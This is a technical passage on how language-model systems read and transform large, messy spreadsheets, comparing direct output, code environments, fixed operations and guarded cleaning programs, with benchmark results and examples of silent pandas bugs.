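A column profile assumes that each column has one heading and one kind of content. Many spreadsheets don't meet this assumption. They may have two levels of headings, merged cells, several tables on one sheet or colours that carry meaning. For such files, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning*, built SpreadsheetAgent, which explores a file one region at a time:

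1. A language model examines parts of the file, for example by running code that prints the first ten rows.
2. Where the layout matters, it can ask for an image of a region, which a second model describes. It can also request the region as a LaTeX table, a text format that preserves merged cells and levels of headings.
3. From these pieces, the model writes a structured sketch of the spreadsheet, with summaries of its rows and columns.
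4. Two checking steps compare the sketch with selected regions, one through images and one through LaTeX. If they find errors, the model revises the sketch.
5. A model receives the finished sketch along with the user's task and can look up further regions as it works.

Ren and colleagues limited each round to 4,000 tokens of context and allowed up to 20 rounds of tool calls. They tested their system, SpreadsheetAgent, on SpreadsheetBench, a set of 912 questions from Excel forums with the original files. On the more lenient of two scoring methods, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 41.7% of the questions with SpreadsheetAgent and 30.6% without it. People solved 71.3%.

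The benefit depended on which model wrote the sketch. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, improved from 16.4% to 22.4% with sketches from the 480-billion-parameter model, but only to 17.5% with its own. The checking steps contributed less, since the smaller model still solved 21.5% without them.

Ren and colleagues needed an average of 97 seconds and about 20 model calls to produce a sketch. That is a lot for a single question about a small file, but users can reuse the sketch because it doesn't depend on the question. For a clean table like the supplier's, a few lines of profiling code do the same job almost instantly.

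### Splitting the table into chunks

Direct output can also handle a table larger than the context window if the user splits the table into chunks and asks for each one separately. At four characters per token, an answer of 128,000 tokens holds about 23,000 target lines, or the monthly lines for about 1,900 products, so eleven chunks cover the supplier file. Smaller chunks probably lead to fewer errors, since the models Haque and colleagues tested copied a list of 100 numbers much more reliably than one of 300.

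The cost still grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, because the model writes the same 1.32 million tokens as before. It also has to read the instructions again for every chunk, which adds substantially to the cost if the chunks are small.

The model can also make inconsistent decisions across separate calls. It might leave the amount empty for "n/a" in one chunk and write 0 in the next. It might read "1.204" as 1,204 euros in a chunk with many amounts in continental European format and as 1.204 euros elsewhere. Detailed instructions reduce such differences only in cases their author foresaw.

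Operations that involve several rows are harder still. For totals, the model or a program can add up each chunk and then combine the results. This doesn't work for a median, since the median of the chunk medians can differ from the whole table's median. To find duplicates, the model has to compare each chunk with every other one. Eleven chunks make 55 pairs, and 110 smaller chunks make 5,995. Sorting needs a further step to merge the sorted chunks. In pandas, removing exact duplicates or sorting a table takes one line of code.

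Another workaround is to summarise earlier parts of the input as the window fills up. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, using a smaller model to write the summaries. It worked fairly well on research questions that depended on a few documents out of 1,000, scoring 70.5%. On OOLONG it scored 46%, hardly more than plain GPT-5, and on OOLONG-Pairs both scored 0.1. A summary is a poor replacement for the source in a table transformation, because the target table needs the individual values.

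### Recursive Language Models

Zhang and colleagues proposed a more general way to keep a long input out of the window, which they call a Recursive Language Model. The user still sends one long text and receives one text in return. In between, the system works as follows:

1. It starts a Python session and stores the entire input in a variable. None of the input goes directly into the model's context, except for a short extract from the beginning.
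2. It tells the model how long the input is, shows it the extract and explains how to access the rest.
3. The model writes code, for example to print a few lines from the middle or to split the text into rows.
4. The session runs the code and keeps any new variables. If the code prints something, the model sees only a shortened version of it.
5. The model writes more code in response, and the cycle repeats.
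6. When the code stores a result in a variable called `Final`, the system stops and returns the content of that variable to the user.

Step 4 keeps the context small. If each round adds at most 2,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens fits about 500 rounds, whatever the length of the input. Step 6 removes the writing limit. If a user pastes the supplier table into such a system, the model can print the first rows, count the patterns, write a transformation program and assign the program's output to `Final`. The user then receives all 240,000 lines, although the model has written only code.

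Giving a model a code tool isn't enough to let it handle tables larger than its context window. Zhang and colleagues describe a common design in which the model can run code, but the input goes into its context first and the model writes the final answer itself, so the limits on input and output length still apply.

The code can also call a language model on parts of the input, which is where the "recursive" in the name comes from. Such calls matter when a step depends on meaning. The researchers tested versions with and without them, using GPT-5 to write the code and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the calls. The scores are out of 100:

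| Task and input length in tokens | Plain GPT-5 | Input in a variable, code only | Input in a variable, code and model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about software projects, 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions about 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| OOLONG, 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs, 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

In the second row, plain GPT-5 scored zero because the input didn't fit in its window. The last row's 32,000 tokens fit easily, so that row tells us more about how well a model uses what it can read. Code alone raised the score there from almost nothing to 43.9.

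On OOLONG, code alone scored 36% and plain GPT-5 scored 44%, a difference of only four of the 50 tasks. The benchmark requires identifying what kind of question each line contains, which code can only approximate by looking for keywords. None of the four benchmarks involves producing a transformed table, and reshaping the supplier file requires no judgement about meaning.

On OOLONG, the version with model calls cost $0.43 per task on average, against $0.14 for plain GPT-5. The typical run cost less than a plain GPT-5 call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that the cost of model calls can grow out of control, but they leave safeguards to future work.

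They also tested two existing coding agents, once with the input in the prompt and once with it in a file, which is close to the choice between pasting a table into a chat and uploading it. With the file, OpenCode running GPT-5 rose from 18% to 64% on the software questions and from 32% to 52% on OOLONG. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 12% to 62% and from 40% to 48%. But OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder fell from 36% to 24% on OOLONG.

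### When a code environment helps

In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, compared plain models with the same models in a code environment that held the input in a variable. They used eight benchmarks with long inputs and two open-weight models. The average scores were:

| Model | Plain | Code environment | Code environment with model calls |
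|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22.6 | 16.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.5 | 36.5 | 46.1 |

The weaker, older model got worse with code, much as PAL had failed to help a model that wrote poor code. The newer model improved, but most of its net gain when its code made no model calls came from one benchmark, which required answering questions from a collection of about 456 million tokens. The model scored 0 on that benchmark without code and 34.7 with it.

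Input length explains part of the pattern. On the benchmark with the shortest inputs, about 31,000 tokens, requiring the newer model to use code lowered its score from 58.2 to 29.8. On one with inputs of about 450,000 tokens, the same requirement raised its score from 28.2 to 49.6. The tasks differed in other ways too, so these results don't show at what length code starts to help. They suggest that a model shouldn't have to use code for a short text it can read directly.

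The researchers also trained a model on short inputs and tested it on longer ones. One task, MRCRv2, requires the model to find one passage among many similar ones and reproduce it, which is close to the copying problem in tables. The training inputs had 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and the test inputs had 2 to 4 million. The versions with a code environment did much better on the longer inputs than the plain model, because a program that solves the short task often solves the long one too.

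This advantage depended on the model writing such a program. One agent sometimes read a fixed number of sections or wrote out long intermediate lists itself, without code. Those strategies worked on short inputs but failed on long ones.

### Keeping data out of the context between steps

Many jobs involve more than one file. Suppose the supplier's amounts are in a company database, and the reshaped table has to go into an accounting system. An agent can reach both through tools, which are functions the model can call. Usually, the result of each tool call goes into the model's context. The model would receive 450,000 tokens of amounts from the database and would still have to write out the transformed table by direct output to pass it to the accounting tool.

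Programmatic tool calling avoids this by making the tools available as functions inside the code. The model can then write a program like this one, in which `get_amounts` and `save_table` stand for the two tools and `reshape` contains the transformation:

```python
wide = get_amounts(supplier="S-114", year=2025)
long = reshape(wide)
save_table("supplier_amounts", long)
print(len(long), "rows saved,", long["amount"].isna().sum(), "without an amount")
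```

The program passes the table from one function to the next in memory, and only the line the program prints enters the model's context. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have both adopted this approach.

However, the model can't detect a problem in data it never reads. If the database returned the amounts for 2024 by mistake, a model that read the rows might detect the wrong year in the column headings, but the line printed by the program above would look normal. To catch the mistake, the program would also have to print the months it found, or stop if any fell outside 2025.

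## How the model writes the program, and the mistakes it makes

When the full table stays out of the model's context, the model has only a description of the job, a profile of the data and perhaps a few sample rows. It has to guess anything these don't specify. A program based on a wrong guess often still runs, and its output can look like an ordinary table.

### Four ways to specify the job

People can tell a model what they want in four ways, and they often combine them. For the supplier file, these would be:

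- An instruction describes the job in words, such as "one row per product and month, with the amount as a number".
- Input-output examples show values before and after, such as "€ 310" and 310.
- A target schema lists the columns of the new table and their types. Here, `product` is text, `month` is a year and month, and `amount` is a decimal number that may be empty.
- A target table is a finished piece of the result, or an existing table that the new one has to match, such as last year's.

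The instruction above doesn't specify whether a month with "n/a" gets a row. The schema specifies the names and types, but if the file had both net and gross amounts, the model couldn't determine from the schema which to use. Examples and target tables define the output exactly, but only for the cases they contain, and someone has to produce them.

Gulwani's forum user ran into this last problem with the product codes, where three programs agreed on the first example. The supplier's amounts behave the same way. Suppose the user gives two examples, "1,204.50" → 1204.5 and "€ 310" → 310. All three rules in this table reproduce both, but they disagree about values the user didn't mention:

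| Rule | "88,20" | "-45.00" | "310 (est.)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete euro signs, commas and spaces | 8820 | -45 | error |
| Delete everything except digits and points | 8820 | 45 | 310 |
| Turn a comma before two final digits into a point, then delete euro signs, other commas and spaces | 88.2 | -45 | error |

All three rules produce the right output for examples like the first two, so adding ten more of those wouldn't narrow the choice. One example with "88,20" would rule out two of the rules, but the user can give it only if they know the file contains such values.

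Each yes-or-no question that a request leaves unanswered, such as whether to keep empty months, doubles the number of programs that satisfy it. With five such questions, 2⁵ = 32 different programs do.

### Turning a loose request into a precise one

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Prompts with Lightweight-to-Powerful LLMs*, describe a case in which one added sentence determined whether Excel's internal dates were converted correctly into readable ones. Excel stores a date as the number of days since, in effect, 30 December 1899, so 1 March 2025 is 45717.

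OpenAI's GPT-4o received three examples and a general request to write a function. The function it wrote treats the number as a day of the year, works out the month and day from a list of month lengths, and attaches the year 2009 to every result. For any number above 365, such as 45717, it returns "00/00/2009" without raising an error.

The researchers then added a sentence stating that the task was to convert an Excel date. With the same three examples, GPT-4o wrote a program that adds the number of days to 30 December 1899, which gives 03/01/2025. The model could already apply Excel's method of counting days, but it hadn't identified the numbers as Excel dates from the examples alone.

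Their system, MegaTran, adds such a sentence automatically:

1. The user names a column, gives a few examples and states the aim loosely, for instance as "string format".
2. A small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, chooses one of six kinds of transformation: formatting, extracting part of a value, looking up a value in a fixed list, calculating, converting units, or other. It also writes a sentence that describes the task. Li and colleagues trained it on a set of more than 200 tasks, which they had labelled by hand.
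3. A larger model, GPT-4o, receives this sentence together with the examples and writes a Python function.
4. The system runs the function on test cases and returns it if it passes all of them.
5. If the function causes an error that is on a checklist of common ones, GPT-4o reads the error message and suggests a fix for the next attempt. In one case, the code had a variable called `women's_size`, and the apostrophe caused a syntax error.
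6. Other errors, such as a missing software package, go into a log. The researchers collected documentation for the logged packages, and the system searches it when new code refers to one of them.

The main results allow three attempts per task. They cover five sets of tasks, each of which transforms the values of a single column. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with GPT-4o, and the last column compares MegaTran with a plain request for code:

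| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Direct output | Plain request for code | MegaTran | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions | 49 | 75.6 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 10.3 |
| Bing searches | 50 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 78.0 | 22.0 |
| Moving data between systems | 46 | 56.5 | 65.2 | 67.4 | 2.2 |
| Common sense | 43 | 65.1 | 55.8 | 74.4 | 18.6 |
| Science | 23 | 30.4 | 39.1 | 65.2 | 26.1 |

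The sets are so small that the gain of 2.2 points amounts to one task and the gain of 26.1 points to six. On three of the five sets, a plain request for code did worse than direct output, so using code was not enough by itself to bring the improvement.

Most of MegaTran's improvement came from the precise sentence. Without that step, it scored 2.2 to 14.0 points lower, depending on the set. Revising code after errors mattered most for the science tasks, where leaving it out lowered the score by 30.4 points. The documentation search made a difference of one task in each of two sets and none in the others. Searching the documentation for every task, even when the code didn't need it, took longer and gave no better results.

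These scores apply only when the user has further correct examples to test against, because MegaTran tried again when a function failed the benchmark's own test cases. A person with only three examples doesn't have those test cases. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, scores were 6 to 14 points lower with one attempt than with three. The revision step relies on error messages, so it can't correct errors that don't produce one.

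### Decisions the user forgot to mention

In larger jobs, one sentence can't cover everything the model needs to know. Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic coding without the cloud*, had eight open-weight models write R scripts to prepare data from Next Steps, a survey that has followed people in England since they were 14. The 20 tasks called for 102 variables, such as ethnicity or household income, and the scripts often had to combine data from several rounds of the survey to produce them.

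The instructions came in two versions. The detailed version spelled out the logic, while the brief one gave only the names of the variables and their categories. With the brief instructions, the best model, gpt-oss-20b, got 63.1% of the variables it produced right, compared with 79.3% with the detailed ones. A categorical variable counted as right if at least 95% of its cells matched the version experienced researchers had prepared.

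Missing answers caused a large share of the errors. The survey uses different codes for them, distinguishing, for example, a refusal to answer from a question that didn't apply. When Nixon and colleagues left missing values out of the comparison, the score of Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model under detailed instructions, rose from 86.2% to 94.4%. With brief instructions, the model scored only 76.5% on this easier measure, so the brief instructions also left out other decisions that mattered.

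A model can ask about an unclear request instead of guessing. In *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL* (Hu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), models first asked about whatever was unclear in a request. A second model, which could see the correct solution, answered in words, and the first model then wrote the code. This made the code more accurate in both Python and SQL. This result is a best case, because a real user may not have thought about the question before and can answer it wrongly.

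### Python, SQL or a fixed set of operations

The model can write a transformation program in several languages. Python with pandas allows almost any operation, usually in several equivalent forms. In SQL, the language of databases, the model describes the result it wants and the database works out the steps. The model can also pick from a fixed set of table operations and fill in their parameters. The supplier job might then look like this:

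```
wide_to_long(keep="product", names_to="month", values_to="amount")
parse_number(column="amount", remove=["€", ","], missing=["n/a"])
sort(by=["product", "month"])
```

Ordinary software translates such lines into pandas or SQL. Before running anything, it can check that the column names exist and that each operation has the parameters it needs. But the model can only use the operations in the set.

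*Text-to-Pipeline* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of program on table preparation. Its benchmark, PARROT, has about 18,000 tasks that take four steps on average. Programs built from a fixed set of 16 operations produced the correct table in 57.5% of cases, pandas programs in 33.8% and SQL queries in 3.1%.

PARROT gives the fixed operations an advantage, however. Ge and colleagues created each task by stringing together some of their 16 operations and having a language model describe the result in words. Every task can therefore be solved with those operations, which isn't true of real jobs. Reshaping is also awkward in SQL. In a database without a special command for it, the supplier query would typically need a separate SELECT statement for each of the twelve months.

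Language models answered questions about databases more accurately with SQL than with Python in *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, October 2026). The study tested four models, two of them in two settings, on 304 questions. When the models wrote code without first setting out their reasoning, SQL was right 24% to 38% of the time and Python 15% to 26%, and SQL led in all six configurations by between 8.22 and 16.45 percentage points. Instructing the models to "think in Python" or "think in SQL" did not reliably improve the results.

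These were questions from BIRD, a benchmark designed for SQL, and they required looking up or calculating a short answer, not producing a new table. The models were small or more than a year old. Hu and colleagues used the same benchmark and found a smaller gap for stronger models. Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters scored 52.9% in SQL and 36.0% in Python, while larger models had a smaller drop. Once the models had received answers to the questions they asked, Python did about as well as SQL.

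Hu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to rules that a database applies without being told and that a Python program has to state. When they translated BIRD's 1,534 reference queries into Python, 370 needed manual work, mostly because of data types and formats. Missing values show how the same request can give different results in the two languages:

- If two tables both have rows without a product code, pandas matches those rows with each other in a join. SQL doesn't.
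- If the program groups amounts by product, pandas drops the rows without a product code unless told otherwise. SQL puts them in a group of their own.
- If a product has "n/a" in all twelve months, its yearly total is 0 in pandas and empty in SQL.

A model that has learned the SQL behaviour can therefore get all of these wrong when it writes pandas code, without any error message. Fixed operations did best on tasks built from those operations, and SQL did best on questions designed for SQL, so neither study shows that SQL is the better language for transforming tables.

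### Planning with operations and writing code for the rest

QuIeTT, a system from February 2026, combines fixed operations with free-form code. Najpande, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *QUIETT*, designed it for messy tables that people want to query later, when nobody yet knows what they will ask. There is no target schema, so the system has to work one out:

1. The model reads the column headings and up to 50 rows. It writes 12 to 20 questions that someone might ask but that the table in its present form can't answer reliably, and it notes the reason for each. For the supplier file, one could be "Which month had the highest total?", which fails because the amounts are text.
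2. The system groups identical reasons into a list of problems and discards the questions.
3. The model writes a plan, which is an ordered list of operations. Each one declares the columns it reads and writes, so the plan fixes the layout of the new table before anything runs.
4. Software carries out the plan with a library of 22 operations, such as parsing a number, splitting text by a pattern or removing duplicates. Where none fits, the model writes Python code for that step alone.
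5. If the generated code fails a few basic checks, the model gets two more attempts. After that, the system keeps the original values and goes on to the next step.

The checks require that the declared columns exist, that no new column is completely empty, and that the number of rows stays the same unless the step is supposed to change it. A step that wrongly emptied a sixth of the supplier's amounts would pass all three.

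Najpande and colleagues measured the quality of the new tables by how well a model could answer questions from them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the F1 score was 79.8 on questions about Wikipedia tables. It dropped to 60.6 when a single agent did both the planning and the coding, and to 53.2 when the system skipped the search for problems. The same model scored 54.7 by querying the original tables with SQL, so transforming the tables without first identifying what to fix did not improve the answers in this test.

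The researchers also traced the values in the new tables to their source cells. Of these values, 86% were exact copies and the other 14% followed from source cells by a fixed rule, such as taking the year from a date. They found no fabricated values. The new table was still worse than the original for 9% of web tables, in most cases because a cell held several values that the program couldn't separate cleanly.

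### Programs that run and programs that are right

The share of generated programs that run can be much higher than the share that are correct. In September 2026, Li, Jiang and colleagues measured the two rates separately in *DATALOGBENCH*. Its 136 tasks require writing logic queries in Datalog, not transforming tables. A Datalog program consists of rules that derive new facts from given ones, such as finding every place someone can reach from a list of direct connections.

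The researchers tested six models that wrote each program in one attempt, and two coding agents. Over up to four rounds, the agents could see compiler errors and any differences from the expected output for one demonstration input. A program counted as right only if its output was correct for every one of a separate set of inputs:

| System | Programs that compiled | Programs that were right |
|---|---|---|
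| GPT 5.6 Sol, one attempt | 74.3% | 53.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol in the Codex agent | 99.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, one attempt | 85.5% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code agent | 99.3% | 86.8% |

The agents nearly eliminated compilation failures, so almost all the remaining failures were ones the compiler couldn't detect. The number of programs that compiled but were incorrect fell much less, from about 29 to 23 for Codex and from 29 to 17 for Claude Code.

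The exact figures don't carry over to table transformation. Datalog's compiler rejects many programs that would start running if they were written in Python, and most of the agents' remaining errors were in recursive tasks, where a rule refers to its own results. Transformations like the supplier job don't need recursion. On the 46 tasks that needed neither recursion nor additional helper relations, both agents were correct about 97% of the time.

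Giving the models one input with its correct output raised the average score by about six points. Describing what each relation meant added little. An example is therefore worth including, even though it can't show what to do in every case.

Programs written for table preparation can also run but produce the wrong table. In the PARROT benchmark, 81% of GPT-4o's programs ran and about 71% produced the right table, so roughly one in eight of the programs that ran was wrong.

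Silent errors are more common in longer analyses. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own work, on 1,054 data analysis tasks. It failed to deliver a result for 84 tasks. Of the results it did deliver, 405 (42%) looked normal but were wrong. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is not among the strongest current models.

The most common kind of silent error was using the wrong data or the wrong part of it, which affected 17.6% of the delivered results. Wrong transformations affected 12.4%. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples of such errors, including a clinical analysis that selects patients by date of visit instead of date of diagnosis. The code can be flawless in these cases. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) separates them from errors in which the agent understands the task but writes the wrong join, filter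 boundary or sorting direction.

### Five bugs that raise no error

The supplier file can show what silent errors look like in the code. The supplier program stops at an amount such as "on request", but one changed word lets it continue:

```python
long["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(long["amount"], errors="coerce")
```

With this setting, pandas leaves a blank wherever it can't convert a value. This is the quickest way past the error for an agent that revises its code until it runs, and a blank may even be right for "on request". But the setting applies to the whole column. If the program also fails to remove the euro signs, more than 38,000 amounts like "€ 310" become blank, and they look the same in the new table as a real "n/a".

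Decimal commas cause a different problem. The supplier program converts amounts like "1.204,50" but gets them wrong. A model that notices such amounts can make things worse by applying the continental rule to the entire column, deleting every point and then turning commas into points. This corrects the three continental amounts in the file but damages more than 90,000 others, for example by turning "415.00" into 41500. The program needs a guard, a condition that must hold before it changes a value. The guard could require that the amount end in a comma followed by exactly two digits.

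Joins can lose rows and duplicate others at the same time. Suppose the company wants to add a category to each product from its catalogue:

```python
merged = long.merge(catalogue, on="product")
```

By default, pandas keeps only products that appear in both tables when merging them. If 150 products are missing from the catalogue, their 1,800 rows disappear. If another 150 are listed twice, perhaps because they changed category, the result has 1,800 extra rows. The new table then has the expected 240,000 rows, but 150 products are missing and 150 count double in every total.

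The join also drops products whose codes are written differently in the two tables, for example in lower case in the catalogue. *DataSage* (2025) names joins between columns in different formats as a common problem in generated code, which often lacks data type checks even when users describe their tables in detail.

Yan and colleagues saw an agent try to place two top-five rankings side by side without a rule for pairing the entries, which produced all 25 combinations. They also saw a join silently drop an entire year. In an example from *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), the error began when the program loaded a file that had no headings. Pandas used the first row of measurements as column names, and a later join made the table 260 times too large.

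Programs can also fill gaps with invented values. It takes only a short line to replace every blank with zero:

```python
long["amount"] = long["amount"].fillna(0)
```

If a product has an amount of 100 in three months and "n/a" in the other nine, replacing "n/a" with zero lowers its monthly average from 100 to 25. The yearly total stays the same, so comparing totals wouldn't reveal the change. The zeros are fabricated, even though the model didn't write them one by one, because the supplier never said the amounts were zero.

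Nixon and colleagues found an error of this type that reversed a research result. A script by Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced usable data, coded some missing incomes as 1 instead of -1. In a simple regression, this changed the estimated effect of being in paid work at 19 on income at 32 from -£38.64 to +£10.60. The script ran without warnings, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistake. The data from Gemma 4 31B gave the same results as the correct data in all six regressions the researchers ran.

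Finally, a program can contain rules that fit only the sample, like the year 2009 in the Excel case. A model that has seen the supplier's 2025 file might name the columns by position:

```python
wide.columns = ["product"] + [f"2025-{m:02d}" for m in range(1, 13)]
```

The line changes nothing for this file, but if someone runs the program on next year's file, it will label every amount from 2026 as 2025. It will also put amounts under the wrong month if the supplier changes the order of the columns.

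The agents in the DatalogBench experiments wrote programs of this kind even though they could test their work. In each run, they submitted about 130 programs that gave exactly the right output for the demonstration input. When Li and colleagues ran these programs on other inputs, about one in eight failed.

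## How a program is tested and corrected before it runs on the whole table

The most direct test of a transformation program is to run it on rows whose correct output someone already knows. These rows form the development set. For the supplier file, a person might choose 150 products and write down the correct amounts by hand. A system can then improve the program in a loop:

1. The system runs the program on the source rows of the development set.
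2. If the program stops with an error, the model receives the error message and corrects the code.
3. If the program finishes, software compares its output with the correct values, cell by cell, and the model receives a list of the differences.
4. The model revises the program, and the system runs the new version.
5. The system keeps the version with the best score so far. It stops when the score is high enough or the attempts run out.

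A code interpreter that retries until the code runs performs only the first two steps. Checking only that code runs is the weakest test, because it misses wrong results that raise no error. In *SQL-RewriteBench* (2026), models had to rewrite database queries without changing their results. DeepSeek V4 wrote 171 queries that ran, but 44 of them gave a wrong result. Of these, 37 returned the right number of rows, so a row count would have missed them too.

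The fifth step matters because a revision can fix one column and break another. *RSIBench-Data* (2026) found this pattern in a different task, where agents prepared training data for language models. In 18 of the 23 cases where an agent continued after its best attempt, its last attempt scored lower.

Feedback may not help a weak model much. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compared revising a failed program with starting over, using code models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Starting over solved more tasks at the two smaller sizes and about as many at the largest. Real feedback did no better than a placebo. The models that usually write transformation programs are much larger and may use feedback better, but starting over is an easy alternative when revisions keep failing.

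A program can also score well by memorising the answers. A program with one line for each of the 150 known products would score 100% but be useless for the other 19,850. *Agentic Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes a system that lowers a program's score when its code overlaps with the examples, is long, or runs slowly. Another defence is to hold back some of the known rows and use them only for a final test.

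A program that makes no mistakes in the final test can still get other rows wrong. If it gets all of n randomly chosen rows right, the true share of wrong rows is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 150 rows the limit is 2%, which in the supplier file could still mean 400 products.

### Rules that change a value only under a condition

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TABCLEAN*, built this loop into a system for cleaning tables. Their system, TabClean, works as follows:

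1. Software selects rows until they contain enough errors and cover the affected columns. A person then corrects these rows, which become the development set.
2. Software computes a table profile from the development set. The profile also notes columns that nearly determine each other, such as city and state.
3. A model diagnoses the errors. It sorts them into ten kinds, such as typos, mixed formats and wrong units, and notes what evidence supports each repair.
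4. A model turns the diagnosis into an ordered plan of repairs, each with a guard.
5. A model writes the plan as a Python program. If the program crashes, a separate step corrects the code without changing the plan.
6. Ordinary software scores the program on the development set and stores it if it is the best so far.
7. A model reviews the wrong cells and marks which repairs to keep, change or remove. The system then returns to step 4.
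8. At the end, the best program runs on the whole table without any model.

In step 3, the model has to separate repairs that the table supports from repairs that only seem plausible. A date in the wrong format has one mechanical correction. If a row lists a different state from every other row for the same city, those other rows support the correction. TabClean attempts both of these repairs but skips those that need outside knowledge, such as completing an unusual address.

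Wang and colleagues define a program as a sequence of clauses, each with six parts:

c = (A, s, g, f, e, π)

A is the column to repair and s is the kind of repair. The guard g decides whether the clause applies, and f is the transformation that computes the new value. The last two parts record the supporting evidence, e, and the clause's place in the order, π. For a row x, the clause produces this value in column A:

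- f(x, A), if g(x, A, Φ, e) = 1
- the old value x_A, otherwise

Φ stands for the table profile. A guard usually combines four conditions, all of which must hold:

g = g_dirty ∧ g_target ∧ g_evidence ∧ g_scope

The program repairs a cell only if the value matches a known wrong pattern and is not already in the correct form, the development set or the profile supports the repair, and the cell is in the intended column or range. If a program damages correct cells, the next plan tightens these conditions or adds another.

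A guarded version of the supplier program could treat the two number styles separately:

```python
text = long["amount"].str.replace(r"[€\s]", "", regex=True)

continental = text.str.fullmatch(r"\d{1,3}(\.\d{3})*,\d{2}", na=False)
english = text.str.fullmatch(r"\d{1,3}(,\d{3})+(\.\d+)?", na=False)

text[continental] = (text[continental].str.replace(".", "", regex=False)
                                      .str.replace(",", ".", regex=False))
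text[english] = text[english].str.replace(",", "", regex=False)
long["amount"] = pd.to_numeric(text, errors="raise")
```

The first guard matches "88,20" and "1.204,50", which end in a comma and exactly two digits. The second matches "1,204.50" and "1,040", where three digits follow each comma. An amount like "415.00" matches neither and needs no change. "1204,50" also matches neither, so its comma stays and the last line raises an error. The earlier version would have deleted the comma and returned 120450.

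TabClean profiles only the development set, which could easily miss a format as rare as the continental style, so counting formats over the whole file is still useful.

TabClean's programs must also keep the table's columns, rows and row order, so the system could clean the supplier's amounts but not turn the twelve monthly columns into rows.

### Accuracy, time and cost on six tables

Wang and colleagues compared TabClean with four other systems. HoloClean uses rules written by experts together with statistics, and Baran learns corrections from labelled examples. Cocoon has a language model write cleaning rules, mostly as text patterns and SQL conditions. IterClean relies on per-row model calls, meaning that a language model finds and corrects the errors itself, a small piece of the table at a time. The scores are F1 on rows outside the development set:

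| Table | Rows | Development rows | TabClean | Best other system | IterClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1,000 | 150 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flight | 2,376 | 110 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Beers | 2,410 | 240 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Tax | 200,000 | 150 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Rayyan (literature records) | 1,000 | 150 | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Movies | 7,390 | 369 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

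On the hospital table, HoloClean and IterClean both did better than TabClean. Many of the table's errors are in addresses and identifiers, where a few corrected rows don't reveal the right value for the others.

IterClean's low scores are weak evidence of how well direct output can perform at its best, because IterClean used a small model, gpt-5-mini, and five labelled rows per table. TabClean had between 110 and 369 labelled rows and used stronger models for planning and coding.

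TabClean's precision was at least 0.99 on every table, but precision in this test measures only damage to correct cells. If a program replaces one wrong value with another, the cell counts as a missed error and lowers recall instead.

On the tax table, the program corrected 118,150 cells, or 97.6% of the errors, and damaged none. One of its clauses turns "7.0" into "7" but leaves rates such as 1.9519792 unchanged. The program can be only as accurate as the development set, however. Another clause removes leading zeros from ZIP codes, so "00627" becomes "627". That matches the benchmark's clean table, but real US ZIP codes have five digits, so the same clause would introduce errors into a mailing list.

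A TabClean program for the tax table took 4.4 minutes and cost 8 cents in model calls. IterClean cost $93.49 and took about 1,900 times as long. The advantage was smaller on small tables, and on Rayyan TabClean cost more than IterClean ($1.66 against $0.85). These prices leave out the one to two hours a person needs to correct the development set, which would usually cost far more than the model calls.

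Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each one contributed:

| Version | Average F1 | Hospital | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| One prompt instead of separate steps | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Full history for every model call, instead of a selection | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| Latest program instead of the best one | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A single prompt was enough for the regular errors in the tax table. Using the latest program instead of the one that scored best on the development set lowered the score on four of the six tables but raised it by 0.03 on the hospital table. The best version on the development set is therefore not always the best on the remaining rows, although a difference this small may be chance.

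Doubling the development set hardly changed the average F1, and halving it lowered it to 0.87. A random 1% of each table gave an average of 0.77. That sample was only ten rows for the hospital table, where F1 fell to 0.13, but 2,000 rows for the tax table, where F1 rounded to 1.00. The number of rows and the variety of errors in them matter more than the percentage.

More expensive models did not always write better programs. When the same model was used in every role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.93 at $1.39 per table. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $11.63 per table and scored only 0.62 on the hospital data. The cheapest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did well on regular errors but scored 0.17 on Rayyan.

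### Combining many imperfect programs

TabClean needs a person to supply correct answers. *Language Models Enable Simple Systems for Generating Structured Views* (Arora, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Evaporate, a system designed to work without those answers. Evaporate turns a collection of documents into a table with one row per document. For example, it extracts each device's classification and the name of an earlier, similar device from reports on medical devices.

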